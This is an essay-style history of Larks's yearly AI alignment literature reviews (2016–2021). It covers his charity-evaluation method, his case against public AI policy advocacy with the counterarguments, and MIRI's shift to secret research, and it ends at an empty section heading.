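# Larks's views on policy work, secrecy and research priorities in the AI alignment literature reviews, 2016–2021

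## What the reviews were and how Larks judged organisations

Each December from 2016 to 2021, a writer using the pseudonym Larks published a review of AI safety research, which aims to make advanced AI systems do what people want and not cause catastrophe. The six reviews appeared on LessWrong and a related site, the EA Forum, which is the discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out where their money and careers do the most good. Larks wrote for individual donors who already worried about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects) and had to choose between a handful of small charities.

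Larks came from institutional investment and likened the job to that of a securities analyst, or of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities. In 2016 he knew of nobody else who compared the safety organisations with each other. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had assessed one of them at length that year but had not compared it with any alternative.

Six organisations matter most for what follows:

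- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, did mathematical research on agents, learning and decisions that universities were unlikely to produce.
- FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mixed technical work with writing on long-term strategy and on other existential risks.
- CHAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell started at Berkeley in 2016, worked on machines that learn what people value from what people do.
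- CSER, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, covered many risks besides AI and leaned towards strategy.
- GCRI, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was a tiny, scattered group under Seth Baum that published a great deal on very little money.
- CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, produced policy research and received $47 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021 alone.

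### The yearly procedure

Larks began by reading the year's papers. He counted each year from December to the end of the following November so that December's papers were not missed. For each paper he asked what it added, and whether AI researchers with no interest in safety would have written it anyway. He gave less credit for a result that someone else would soon have produced. He gave most of the credit for a joint paper to the first author's organisation, and if an author belonged to both a university and a safety group, he credited the safety group. He generally did not check the proofs, and he relied on researchers' own reports of their simulation results.

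Next he compared each organisation's output with its budget. Global health charities can be compared by years of life saved and companies by profit, but nobody can observe how much a paper lowers the risk from AI, so this step never produced a ratio. In the 2016 review, Larks named the five papers he thought most valuable that year. MIRI had produced two of them alone and contributed to a third, FHI had produced one jointly with the AI company DeepMind, and the fifth came from authors mostly outside the charities. He then noted that MIRI had spent about $1.75 million and FHI about $1.4 million, and used his judgement to weigh the two. Two years later he wrote that he had "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science".

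This measures average value for money, whereas a donor wants to know what the next dollar will buy. Open Philanthropy had tried to estimate that by asking to see papers from MIRI's newest staff. Larks thought this was probably a mistake. Investors know that a company can buy growth in a small new division to hide decay in its main business, and he suspected a research group could do the same with good new hires.

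The third step was to estimate how urgently each group needed money:

reserves in years = (cash + promised grants) ÷ next year's budget

In 2018 he also subtracted funding already committed for the coming year from the budget, but he later stopped doing so. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which hires staff and buys services for university research groups, had about $2.4 million at the end of 2021 and planned to spend $2 million in 2022, so it had enough for 1.2 years. Larks called such figures only suggestive, since some groups shared their financial details and others did not.

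Larks objected to large reserves because money in the bank funds no research and a charity with large reserves no longer has to convince donors. He also considered what would happen if donors wanted a charity to hold less than it thought prudent. The charity would cut its activities to make its money last, and donors would see the smaller budget and conclude that it needed even smaller reserves. This would repeat until the charity's budget reached zero and the money had gone to groups that spend it promptly. Larks counted this in favour of the donors' lower target.

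In 2018 Larks discounted appeals from charities that wanted more than twelve months of reserves. A commenter objected that a charity with one fundraising drive a year and a twelve-month target would come close to bankruptcy every year, while eighteen months would give it half a year to recover from a bad drive. Larks first replied that he asked about reserves just before the December giving season, so a charity with twelve months of reserves could raise nothing and still last until the next December, when donors could rescue it. He then conceded that this was unfair, because it meant "playing donor-of-last-resort" with the other December donors, and that eighteen months might be more reasonable. In the 2020 and 2021 reviews he accordingly objected only to charities that wanted much more than about eighteen months.

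Larks estimated in 2018 that CSER held enough money for 1.25 years of spending, MIRI about 1.5 and CHAI about 2, so all three exceeded the old limit but only CHAI clearly exceeded the new one. He still gave money to CHAI that year, so the limit was evidently one consideration among several.

Before publishing, Larks sent draft sections to the organisations concerned, six in 2016 and at least 22 in 2021. This caught errors but also gave the organisations some influence. FHI asked to be left out in 2017, and Larks complied apart from a few lines on its papers, though he said FHI would otherwise have been a strong candidate for donations. GCRI told him things in 2018 that he could not repeat and that may have affected his conclusion. In 2021 he also asked each group which other organisation it would most like to see funded. The clear winner was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations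 and makes grants, many to individual researchers.

Larks gave his own donation decision last, in rot13, an easily reversed code that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along the alphabet. He encoded it only so that readers could reach their own view before seeing his.

### Papers before outreach, records before talent

Larks judged organisations on papers and mostly ignored outreach, events and advice to governments, because papers are far easier to measure. Interest in AI safety was growing fast, he wrote, but nobody could tell whom to credit for it. His main example in 2016 was the Future of Life Institute, which had persuaded many leading AI researchers to sign an open letter on safety. He thought its real work was building consensus, but he could not say how much of the change in attitudes it had caused.

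His other reason was his belief that progress "has to come by persuading AI researchers", and that good technical work persuades them but popular or political campaigns do not. A donor who rejects that belief has much less reason to rank charities by their papers, even if papers are convenient to count.

A donor who judges organisations by their papers has to decide what counts as a paper. When Larks asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, it pointed him to mathematical results on its own online research forum. He declined to score them until somebody wrote them up properly, because he thought outsiders could not otherwise assess them. He acknowledged that 2017 looked like a weak year for MIRI after a strong 2016 if only published papers counted, but that its research might have been speeding up if the forum posts were included.

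In 2016 Larks complained that CSER had published no research over several years. CSER's director replied that its first researcher had arrived only in autumn 2015, and that before then it had one part-time employee, who raised funds and planned. The director argued that new researchers in a new field could hardly have got papers through journals within a year. In the comments under the 2018 review, the director listed 14 further publications that Larks had not covered, though many were on biodiversity and other subjects outside the review's scope.

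The second choice was to trust track records over talent. Larks thought many funders followed a "Great Man theory of investment", in which they find somebody very clever who understands the problem and pay them. He saw some merit in this, but less than they did. This approach favours people who talk well and people whom the funder already knows socially, and a small donor can seldom fund a lone researcher anyway. He also argued in 2016 that giving money to organisations keeps them accountable. He added that if only the researchers' skill mattered, it would make little difference which organisation got the money to hire them.

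Judging organisations by past output penalises new ones. Larks accepted this and thought they should be funded as start-ups are, first by people who know the founders and then by the wider public once there are accounts to read. CHAI is the case where this worked as he intended. It opened in August 2016 with more than $5 million, and he wrote that if it could not produce a good amount of research with that, more money was unlikely to help. He first reviewed it in detail in 2018, and its work impressed him. He also looked slightly beyond past output by asking organisations who had joined and who had left, though they were much more willing to discuss who had joined. In 2018 he planned to pay individual researchers directly, but only for useful work they had already done.

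### The research flywheel

The preference for papers rested on a simple model of how the field grows, which Larks called the research flywheel. Researchers identify interesting problems, which attract more people, some of them because they find a good puzzle hard to resist. Solving some of these problems gives the field credibility and prestige, which attracts still more people, and the cycle repeats. The model appeals to donors because one grant pays for both research and recruitment.

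In the 2021 review, Larks added that as the field grew, this cycle was supposed to lead a rising share of all AI researchers to care about safety. They would adopt safer techniques voluntarily because workers, managers and specialist investors wanted them to, with no role for politicians, governments or voters. He named China as one weakness in this plan.

The reviews contain one good piece of evidence for the early part of the cycle. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI and elsewhere, listed safety problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on. A year later Larks counted about 95 papers that responded to it. But he did not want to give much credit to work that made present systems safer without addressing the big problems, because he thought it probably hastened the arrival of unsafe human-level AI. He also complained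 that the field's new respectability had drawn in a lot of weak papers, many of which amounted to telling a machine to learn ethics from data. The cycle did bring more work into the field, but it did not favour the research he wanted. He offered no evidence for the last step, from a larger field to safer practice across the industry, and said only that he hoped for it.

Larks argued that when a field silently ignores bad work, each reader has to find out independently that it is bad. Several times he had learned only by chance that people he respected thought poorly of a paper he had admired. He nevertheless said he would mostly stay silent about bad papers himself, because he disliked acting unilaterally. Readers therefore could not tell whether he had left out a paper because he had not got round to it or because he thought it worthless.

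### Reception, and why the reviews stopped

Readers liked the reviews. By the end of 2017, the first was tied for the most upvoted post in the EA Forum's history. One reader commented on the LessWrong copy, *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, that it addressed exactly the problem they had been debating. Another thought it useful to anyone who wanted an overview of MIRI's and FHI's papers, whether or not they were a donor. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, a response on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research, praised the volume of the work and Larks's willingness to distil it.

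CEA, the Centre for Effective Altruism, also gave the 2018 review first place and $999 in the EA Forum Prize for that December. The six voters were three forum moderators and the three users with the most accumulated upvotes. The announcement called the review "an elegant summary of a complicated cause area" and singled out the advice on how to read it, the hidden conclusions and the disclosure of Larks's standards and personal ties. These qualities suited the forum's aim of informing readers before persuading them, and the prize was more for presentation than for the verdicts. Larks commented that the hope of winning had made him put in more time and effort.

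There was no seventh review. Larks (2022), in *Larks's Quick takes*, a thread of short forum posts, announced the end on 30 August and gave four reasons. The work took too much time. He now had many conflicts of interest. He had partly written the reviews to stay involved in the community, and that was no longer in doubt. The remaining reason concerned the readers he had been writing for. Large funders such as Open Philanthropy and the foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had moved into the field, and he thought this left a small donor three options:

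- Give to a large organisation that the big funders support. They will probably give correspondingly less, so it hardly matters which one the donor picks.
- Give to a large organisation that they have rejected, and very likely be wrong.
- Give to a small one they have never heard of, where Larks probably could not help either.

This is a strong argument if the big funders choose well and keep paying, but FTX went bankrupt that November. Larks had also noted in the 2021 review that almost everyone able to evaluate Open Philanthropy's choices had either taken its money or might want to, which is a reason to value a reviewer who writes for someone other than Open Philanthropy. In replies to Larks, Nuño Sempere suggested a research assistant, a post Larks had advertised the previous December, and argued that the reviews could now do good by changing the minds of the large funders. Ozzie Gooen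 replied that the reviews' total benefit might be higher than ever, though Larks's time had presumably become more valuable too.

Larks later described the reviews as a huge amount of somewhat painful work and said he had never known how many people they helped. They received many upvotes, but so did posts that had taken far less effort. A few donors told him, sometimes years afterwards, that the reviews had been useful, generally without saying how useful. The highlight was probably a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, which Larks heard about only long afterwards. He didn't know of anything Suleyman had done as a result.

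## The case against pushing for AI policy, and the replies

Larks's research flywheel has no role for governments, and from the first review to the last he argued that safety advocates should mostly not press them for regulation. The 2016 version of the argument opens with the case for government intervention. Unsafe AI research endangers people who have no say in it. Economists call this a negative externality, and their usual remedies are taxes and legal liability. The risk of an irreversible catastrophe might even justify outright regulation. Larks noted that many people's intuition is to use the state in this way, but wrote that he now thought this was a mistake. Later reviews omitted this opening and gave only his objection to policy work.

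He gave four premises:

1. Officials make policy on technical subjects together with outside experts and the interest groups that lobby them. Subjects on which the general public has strong feelings are different.
2. Unless leading machine-learning researchers agree, no useful policy will pass.
3. Pushing directly for regulation looks hostile to those researchers. They may take it for the kind of ignorant opposition that genetically modified food met, and the subject may split into two camps as climate change did. Agreement then becomes less likely.
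4. Researchers who see safety law as a burden to endure or evade will be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily, and the law itself may achieve nothing.

He concluded that policy outreach to the general public is "probably negative in expectation", meaning that it probably does more harm than good when averaged over the possible outcomes.

### How the wording changed

Larks repeated the argument almost word for word in 2017 and gave it the heading "Politics" in 2018. In 2021 he still drew the same conclusion about the public, but he used nuclear power differently in his argument.

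In the early reviews, Larks cited nuclear power both as a technology that ignorant people oppose and as the only field he could think of where scientists are fairly happy with punitive safety rules. He pointed out that many of the people who first raised concerns about nuclear power were scientists. This made it a model for AI, where researchers would have to become worried before they would accept rules. By the 2020 review he had added that the same rules basically ended progress in nuclear power, with great harm to the climate, and he kept the point in the 2021 review.

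The addition makes regulation look worse, but it fits poorly with the rest of the argument. Larks had warned that AI safety rules might be totally ineffective, but here he described rules strong enough to stop an industry. Stopping nuclear power was a loss because the world needed clean electricity. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone might take the same history as evidence that regulation can hold back a dangerous technology. Larks wrote in 2021 that if nobody did AI research without regard for safety, there would be little risk and little hurry, though the world would miss some benefits. He also overstated the history. France built a large fleet of reactors under state safety regulation and still gets most of its electricity from them.

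The later reviews also widened the claim about who makes policy from technical subjects to most subjects, "especially those that are more technical than emotional".

### Testing the steps

The 2016 review contains a little evidence that officials take their lead from researchers. The White House's report on AI that year referred to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and to the Future of Life Institute's open letter, both of which carried the names of mainstream researchers. It did not refer to the submission MIRI had sent the White House, which Larks thought was pretty good. Larks didn't think the omission proved much, and three documents are very few, but this is the pattern he would have expected.

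The claim that no useful policy can pass without expert consensus is much stronger, and Larks offered no evidence for it. His own example, climate change, is a poor fit. Climate scientists agree about the main facts, yet political parties have fought over climate policy for decades, so expert agreement is clearly not enough to produce policy. The political fight also did not destroy the scientists' agreement, which is the damage Larks feared in AI. His worry is more plausible for AI in one respect, because the law would restrict the same researchers he wanted to persuade. They might well resent it in a way that climate scientists, who do not run power stations, do not resent a carbon tax.

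Two surveys suggest how long the wait for consensus might be. In 2017 Katja Grace and colleagues published the opinions of hundreds of AI researchers. Larks took the results to mean that most of them found the argument for catastrophic risk somewhat plausible but doubted that anyone could do anything useful about it soon. In 2021 Baobao Zhang and colleagues reported what researchers at the big machine-learning conferences thought about ethics and governance. Larks was surprised and disappointed that these experts were less concerned than the general public about value alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually value. He questioned how literally one could take such surveys. But if the result is right, persuading the experts first would mean starting with the less worried audience.

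Resentful researchers are plausibly harder to persuade, though Larks cited no study of this. Some of his thinking came from Seth Baum of GCRI, whose 2016 paper on promoting safe AI discussed how to avoid alienating the people whose help the field needs. Baum warned, for example, against describing AI development as an arms race. He was not against working with powerful outsiders, since he thought the military and the car industry might help to spread a culture of safety.

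DNA synthesis offers some support for relying on researchers to take care voluntarily. In 2020 Larks was pleasantly surprised to learn from *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, that companies screened about 80% of DNA synthesis for dangerous material, largely without legal compulsion. But a customer who wanted to avoid screening could look for a supplier that didn't do it.

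A second case is more awkward for him. In 2021 he called a paper by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield on EU competition law excellent. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as people across most tasks). Hua and Belfield argued that keeping this promise might break the EU's rules against collusion. Larks suggested three ways out that they had not considered: stay out of the EU, count on enforcement being too slow to matter, or push for weaker antitrust law. The last is policy advocacy. Even companies that want to cooperate voluntarily may need the law changed first.

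Larks also left out a step, because most of his argument concerns lobbying for regulation but his conclusion concerns public outreach. To connect them, a reader has to assume that a worried public will demand clumsy rules, or that popular campaigns will make the safety movement look foolish to researchers. Larks did fear the second. In 2017 he was pessimistic about a publicity project that CSER was preparing, because popular efforts could harm the field's credibility. The project turned out to be a modification of *Civilization V* that let players research superintelligence. A year later he reported that it had attracted some media attention, which "seemed less bad than I expected". He had been too pessimistic about this project, though one computer game is weak evidence about public outreach in general.

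### Verdicts on policy papers and groups

In 2018 researchers from FHI, CSER, OpenAI and elsewhere published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long report for policymakers on how people might misuse AI systems with narrow abilities. Larks thought it introduced the threats well, but he valued it less because it barely covered existential risk and he was sceptical that politicians could help with AI safety. He thought its main benefit was credibility that the field could use later.

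CSER had the most to lose from this attitude. Larks wrote that strategy work is closely tied to outreach, such as lobbying the British government, which he found too hard to evaluate. That December he compared CSER with GCRI and donated to GCRI, which had produced perhaps as much on a far smaller budget. The following year he judged CSER's research too unfocused to justify a donation for AI work (*2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*). Budget and focus explain these decisions at least as well as any dislike of policy does. Still, a donor who valued CSER's access to Parliament would have had reason to decide differently.

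Larks was kinder to some policy work in 2021. *Future Proof*, by Ord and colleagues, recommended that the British government appoint a chief risk officer and keep AI systems from controlling nuclear weapons. Larks thought its approach to bringing about change was more realistic than that of many earlier policy papers. He also described the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that connects researchers on extreme risks with the British government, as unusually skilful. These verdicts are consistent with his argument, because both groups offered expert advice to officials, which is how he believed good policy comes about, and he had never said that such advice does harm.

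Larks was less enthusiastic about the windfall clause, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues that AI companies promise in advance to give away a share of any enormous profits. The promise costs almost nothing today and could be worth a great deal if one company came to dominate the economy. In 2020 he wrote that he was glad people were working on new forms of governance, but that this one would do little to reduce existential risk. He thought encouraging AI companies to merge might do more. In a 2023 forum post, he argued that a windfall clause could make the race between AI companies worse. Both times he objected to the effects of a particular policy, and one can agree with him without believing that policy work in general backfires.

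The EU's draft AI Act, which Larks discussed in 2021, imposed strict duties, such as technical documentation and human override, on AI in uses it classed as high-risk, including biometrics, utilities and the vetting of individuals. Larks objected that it regulated systems according to how people use them rather than how powerful they are. As he read the text, it did not cover systems before deployment, and it explicitly exempted AGI outside the high-risk uses. Much of DeepMind's work would therefore escape the law for three separate reasons: Britain had left the EU, much of the work had not reached the market, and AGI was not a focus of the law. He did like the ban on subliminal messaging, because he did not want AI systems changing people's values.

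Supporters could reply that the Act would create institutions which might later regulate AGI. Larks accepted this in theory but thought that the EU often leaves bad rules unamended and that politicians might lose interest. Legislators later changed the draft, and the law the EU adopted in 2024 put duties on developers of general-purpose models and stricter ones on developers of the most powerful models. This shows that a law first drafted for everyday uses could grow to cover the kind of system Larks worried about, but it does not refute him, because he had been thinking of laws already in force.

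### Party politics

Larks also had a separate worry about party politics, which he discussed openly only in the early reviews. In 2016 he quoted Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of work on existential risk, who avoids heated political debates because they would get in the way of reducing that risk. Larks recommended that organisations stop their senior staff from airing controversial political opinions in public. He also thought researchers who want to inform policy need to be credible with both parties, and complained that executives at CEA had promoted a partisan view of effective altruism.

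In later reviews this worry mostly appears in passing remarks. Larks wrote in 2018 that nearly all the bad actors in two of Baum's papers on misinformation were right-wing groups. In 2021 he said that CSET had good connections to the US government, especially the Democratic Party. He thought CSET had obviously written its study of AI-generated disinformation for a left-wing audience, which he said made sense because it was trying to influence a Democratic administration. He also listed a GCRI statement condemning the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and thought its link to global genocide was a bit of a stretch.

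The slant he pointed out in these cases was always to the left, which may reflect the organisations, the reviewer or both. Concern about partisanship is reasonable whichever way a group leans, because a think tank with allies in only one party may lose much of its influence at the next election. But this is a reason for groups to do policy work in a non-partisan way, not for donors to avoid policy work altogether.

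### The case for policy work

*Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work* (2018), which Larks included in that year's review, records a long disagreement between Richard Ngo, who was optimistic about people going into AI policy, and Ben Pace, who was pessimistic. They looked for cruxes, meaning claims on which their disagreement depended, and found that they differed about where large impact comes from, a question much broader than AI. Anyone who thinks a few people with new ideas produce most progress will want talented people to do research, while those who think institutions decide what happens to such ideas will want some talented people in government.

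CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, gave examples of the second kind in the comments under Larks's 2018 review, after a reader asked which work he was proudest of. He said that the *Malicious Use* report had significantly influenced the debate. Although it dealt with present-day AI, it also introduced ideas that might matter more as AI advanced, such as tracking computer hardware and limiting what researchers publish. CSER had also written briefings on AI safety and existential risk for the House of Lords, at its request. While Natalie Jones, a Cambridge PhD student, was finishing a paper on how Parliament could represent future generations, CSER helped her and other students set up the parliamentary group that the paper recommended.

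These are a director's claims about his own organisation, and a parliamentary group has much less force than a law. But the claims are directly relevant to Larks's picture of policy as something officials make with outside experts. Someone has to fill that role, and in this case officials approached a safety group. The account contains no sign that AI researchers took offence.

Timing is another reason to start early, and some of the best evidence for it is in Larks's own reviews. In 2021 he discussed a paper by Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and colleagues on the US government's existing powers over AI. He approved of their focus on existing law because in the financial crisis of 2008, and again in March 2020, the government had responded largely by repurposing programmes and powers it already had. If governments behave this way in emergencies, people who want a good response to an AI emergency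 need to get the right powers into law beforehand, possibly before the experts agree.

A movement that waits for consensus will also miss some opportunities, because they can disappear. In 2020 researchers from FHI and CSER urged Parliament to have a planned research funding agency work on existential risk. The agency was a project of Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser. Larks thought the request worthwhile, if ambitious, but feared that the opportunity had been lost because Cummings had since left.

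All of this supports quiet work with officials, which Larks's argument partly allows. Holly Elmore (2023), in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, defended public pressure, which Larks thought harmful. She argued that the safety movement had many people working inside laboratories and governments but had neglected pressure from outside, which could complement their efforts. On this view, a politician is more likely to act on a concern raised by both advisers and voters than on one raised by advisers alone. Larks would presumably reply that public pressure might produce a bad law and lose the researchers' goodwill. They disagree mainly about how researchers would react, and neither had much evidence from AI itself.

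A reader of the 2017 review had suggested a simple test, which was to assume that public outreach does good and see how the conclusions change. Larks did not publish such a comparison. The Future of Life Institute and CSER would probably have gained most from that assumption.

### Does policy have to wait for experts to agree?

The events of 2023 are the closest thing to a test. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In November Britain hosted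 an international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration recognising AI's potential for catastrophic harm.

The order of the last two events fits Larks's argument, since prominent experts spoke first and governments followed. But the public campaign for a pause came before both, and it evidently did not stop the experts from signing in May. Governments also acted while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and as eminent as Hinton and Bengio, continued to dismiss the risk of extinction. This suggests that governments need a good number of respected experts on one side, which is much less than consensus. The inference is uncertain because the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had alarmed researchers, voters and politicians at the same time, and it may explain more of what followed than any campaign or statement does. The declaration was also not binding,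 so Larks could still say that no useful policy had passed.

Soon afterwards, in January 2024, MIRI, whose mathematical research Larks had long considered irreplaceable, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It said alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree internationally to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. This change suggests that the choice between Larks's approach and its rivals depends heavily on how much time is left, though it doesn't show that public advocacy works. Persuading experts one good paper at a time is attractive if dangerous AI is several decades away. If it is a few years away, the experts may not agree until it is too late for any policy to help, and a donor could reasonably accept some risk of annoying them.

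## Secret research and what donors are owed

Larks compared charities by reading their papers, so he had a problem when one of them stopped publishing. Each review from 2018 to 2021 had a short passage headed "Openness" on what researchers should publish and what donors should do about those who don't.

Larks thought there was a strong case against openness in capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful, and he gave no credit to programmes that promised to "democratize AI". He thought openness was clearly best for a lot of safety research. The hard cases were safety results that might also help somebody build more powerful systems, and other infohazards (true information that could do harm if it spread). He thought researchers should not publish these.

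When research is secret, donors cannot read the work they are paying for, so they cannot easily tell whether a researcher who publishes nothing is doing something vital or slacking off. If donors fund everyone who says their work is important and has to be secret, charlatans will say the same. If donors refuse to fund secret work, they reward researchers for revealing dangerous information to raise money. Larks even wondered whether it was wise to publicise that somebody else was doing secret research.

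He became less sure about capabilities in 2018. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses how careful to be, s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In this model, disaster is more likely when the teams know each other's abilities. Nuño Sempere and a forum user called rk argued that this result came mostly from a jump in the model, where a team that can see it is slightly behind can turn a certain loss into a certain win by being slightly less careful. If a small cut in safety only slightly improved a team's odds, the team would have much less reason to make it.

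Larks agreed and wrote that this lowered his confidence that openness was bad, but he kept the words "strong case" in every later review. This is defensible, because the model is about teams knowing how much progress their rivals have made. One can accept rk and Sempere's point and still worry that published methods help careless developers catch up.

Larks also approved of some delays in publication. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months, and critics pointed out that computer security researchers normally publish the flaws they find after a short wait. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in 2020 that this custom might not suit AI. Larks thought it was important to rebut the critics' argument.

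Larks was stricter about work that was safe to publish, which he wanted to be free to read. In 2019 he gave less credit for books sold at market prices, because the sales already paid the author. Seth Baum of GCRI replied that most papers are for other researchers, who generally have access to the journals, and that open-access journals often charge authors hundreds or thousands of dollars. He added that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would probably have got far less attention if Bostrom had published it himself. In the next two reviews Larks shortened the point to one sentence and called it a much less important issue.

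### MIRI stops publishing

In November 2018 MIRI announced a policy of nondisclosure-by-default, under which "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless it decided to release them, which it would usually do only if it expected a specific benefit for safety. A year earlier, Larks had understood that MIRI would do some secret research on top of its existing work, but under the new policy nearly all of its work would be secret.

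MIRI's director, Nate Soares, gave the reasons for its secrecy in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. In 2017 MIRI had started new projects on ways of building AI that people could understand from the start, using engineers as well as mathematicians. Soares wrote that MIRI was in a hurry, and that its researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders, who would get little from them. The researchers also worried that their insights might help somebody build more powerful AI. They had found that they thought more freely if they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers only when somebody wanted to publish it.

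Only some of these reasons concern infohazards, while the others are about saving time. A donor might accept secrecy for dangerous results but not for results that are merely tedious to write up, and under a blanket policy outsiders cannot tell which kind is being withheld. Larks discussed the policy almost entirely as a question of infohazards, which was, if anything, generous to MIRI.

Larks found secret research "very awkward to deal with". He did not want researchers to publish too early for the sake of funding. He also thought that without secrecy they might avoid risky topics altogether, just as people in business no longer put sensitive information in emails. If somebody had to do secret research to save the world, it wasn't clear to him that anyone was much better placed than MIRI.

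But a group might publish nothing for many other reasons. Larks suggested that it might have failed to produce anything publishable, might enjoy fooling itself that it had exciting secrets, or might be doing something bad and not want to get caught. The following year he added that MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, so they probably did believe their work was important, but that talented, reclusive teams have often spent years on pointless projects.

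Secrecy could also slow research by putting off potential recruits. Larks pointed out that when a group hides its best results, the field looks unproductive to them. He knew of one result that MIRI had held back in 2010 for similar reasons. As far as he knew, MIRI had never released it, and he thought everyone might have forgotten it.

Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, with a few exceptions. One was *Embedded Agency*, a series of posts by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski on how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of. Larks found it very intuitive, but thought it contained little new to people who had worked through MIRI's earlier papers.

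### Ways to trust work that nobody can read

Larks considered leaving secret research to people of impeccable character whose moral code donors understood and trusted. He wanted their morality to be deontological, meaning they would treat rules such as "do not lie" as binding even when breaking them seemed to do good. He presumably feared people who cared only about results might deceive donors if they thought it would help save the world. He did not think MIRI met this standard, and said the same of many other organisations. Even if MIRI had met it, honest researchers there could still have fooled themselves about their work.

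Larks next suggested that major donors could read the secret work and endorse it for the benefit of small donors. He saw no sign of such an arrangement at MIRI. He joked that if there was one, MIRI was keeping it secret from him, which was perhaps reassuring about its ability to keep secrets. In April 2020 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years, but its short public notice contained no assessment of the unpublished research, so small donors could infer only that a large donor was still willing to fund MIRI.

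Larks also wondered whether MIRI's staff would leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping infohazards to themselves. Such leaks might expose fraud, but they wouldn't expose a team that had sincerely fooled itself, because its members wouldn't have done anything wrong. In 2021, after somebody leaked Facebook's research on whether its products made users unhappy, Larks passed on the writer Nir Eyal's point that forced openness of this kind also gives companies less reason to study such problems.

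Larks didn't discuss the option of having an outside expert with no money at stake read the work and report only whether it deserves funding. This would catch idleness and self-deception better than leaks would. But MIRI would have to find someone independent who could judge the work and keep it secret, and in such a small field there may have been hardly anyone.

### The decision, and how the programme ended

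Larks had donated to MIRI for many years because he thought its work groundbreaking and hard to replace. In the coded conclusion of the 2018 review, he wrote that he could not "in good faith" donate that year, given MIRI's lack of disclosure. He also noted that it had large reserves and a bigger budget than any other organisation except perhaps FHI. The lack of disclosure was probably the deciding reason, since he gave to CHAI even though its reserves would last longer. He decided against donating to MIRI even though he had once been a summer fellow there and still had friends on the staff.

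He repeated his main reason almost word for word in 2019. That year he also discussed two academic philosophers' criticisms of functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. Larks thought most of their objections were mistaken, but the philosophers convinced him that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were criticising. He took this as a sign of MIRI's isolation, which he thought secrecy had probably made worse. MIRI asked him to mention that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had recently accepted one of its papers on the subject.

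MIRI was much more open about its money than about its research findings. In the comments on the 2019 review, a reader asked why its spending had risen from $3.75 million to $6 million in a year, which seemed to the reader a lot for 18 employees. MIRI's chief operating officer replied that it now had 30 employees, having roughly doubled its staff since 2017, and linked to budgets and audited accounts. When the reader asked about a $0.8 million item for the "cost of doing business", the officer said that just over half of it was rent.

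In 2020 Larks wrote that MIRI seemed to have good people and that the little it released was strong, but he could not support funding a large organisation for many years without tangible evidence. Days later, MIRI announced that the research it had started in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was changing direction. It wound the projects down, and most of its engineers left. Larks reported this in the 2021 review and said it did not significantly change his opinion of MIRI, because he had never given the secret programme much credit.

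The failure doesn't show that MIRI had been misleading anyone. The best fit among Larks's three explanations for silence is the most innocent one, that the researchers had not produced what they hoped to. MIRI itself also reported the failure, which a charlatan living on donations would have had little reason to do. The failure doesn't prove that the projects weren't worth trying, since ambitious research often fails when it is public too. Outside critics might have found the flaws sooner, but nobody can check this because MIRI kept most of the details private even after abandoning the projects. For the same reason, other researchers couldn't learn much from the failure.

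The case does show how little evidence donors had. MIRI spent about $17 million across all its activities from 2018 to 2020, and for most of that time the only evidence about the secret research was MIRI's own account, which turned out to be fairly reliable. In its 2019 report MIRI had already said that progress was slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight because he thought differences in how organisations rated themselves mostly reflected how optimistic or salesy they were. Discounting self-assessments is sensible for a charity whose papers donors can read, but it is a poor rule for a secret programme, where a frank admission may be the best evidence available.

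His refusal to give credit for unseen work also has an obvious drawback: a donor who follows this rule avoids funding secret programmes that fail, but also misses any that succeed. One failure is not enough to show which mistake is worse. The rule also did not discipline MIRI, which kept its policy of nondisclosure and had about $30 million by the end of 2021, enough for roughly five years, mainly because of some large cryptocurrency donations.

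Larks may also have undercounted what MIRI did publish. A LessWrong reader asked why neither the 2020 nor the 2021 review mentioned infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how an agent can learn when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. MIRI had named it one of its two most interesting pieces of public work in 2020. Larks agreed that it seemed connected with MIRI and said he might add it later.

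### Anonymous grants and an unexplained ban

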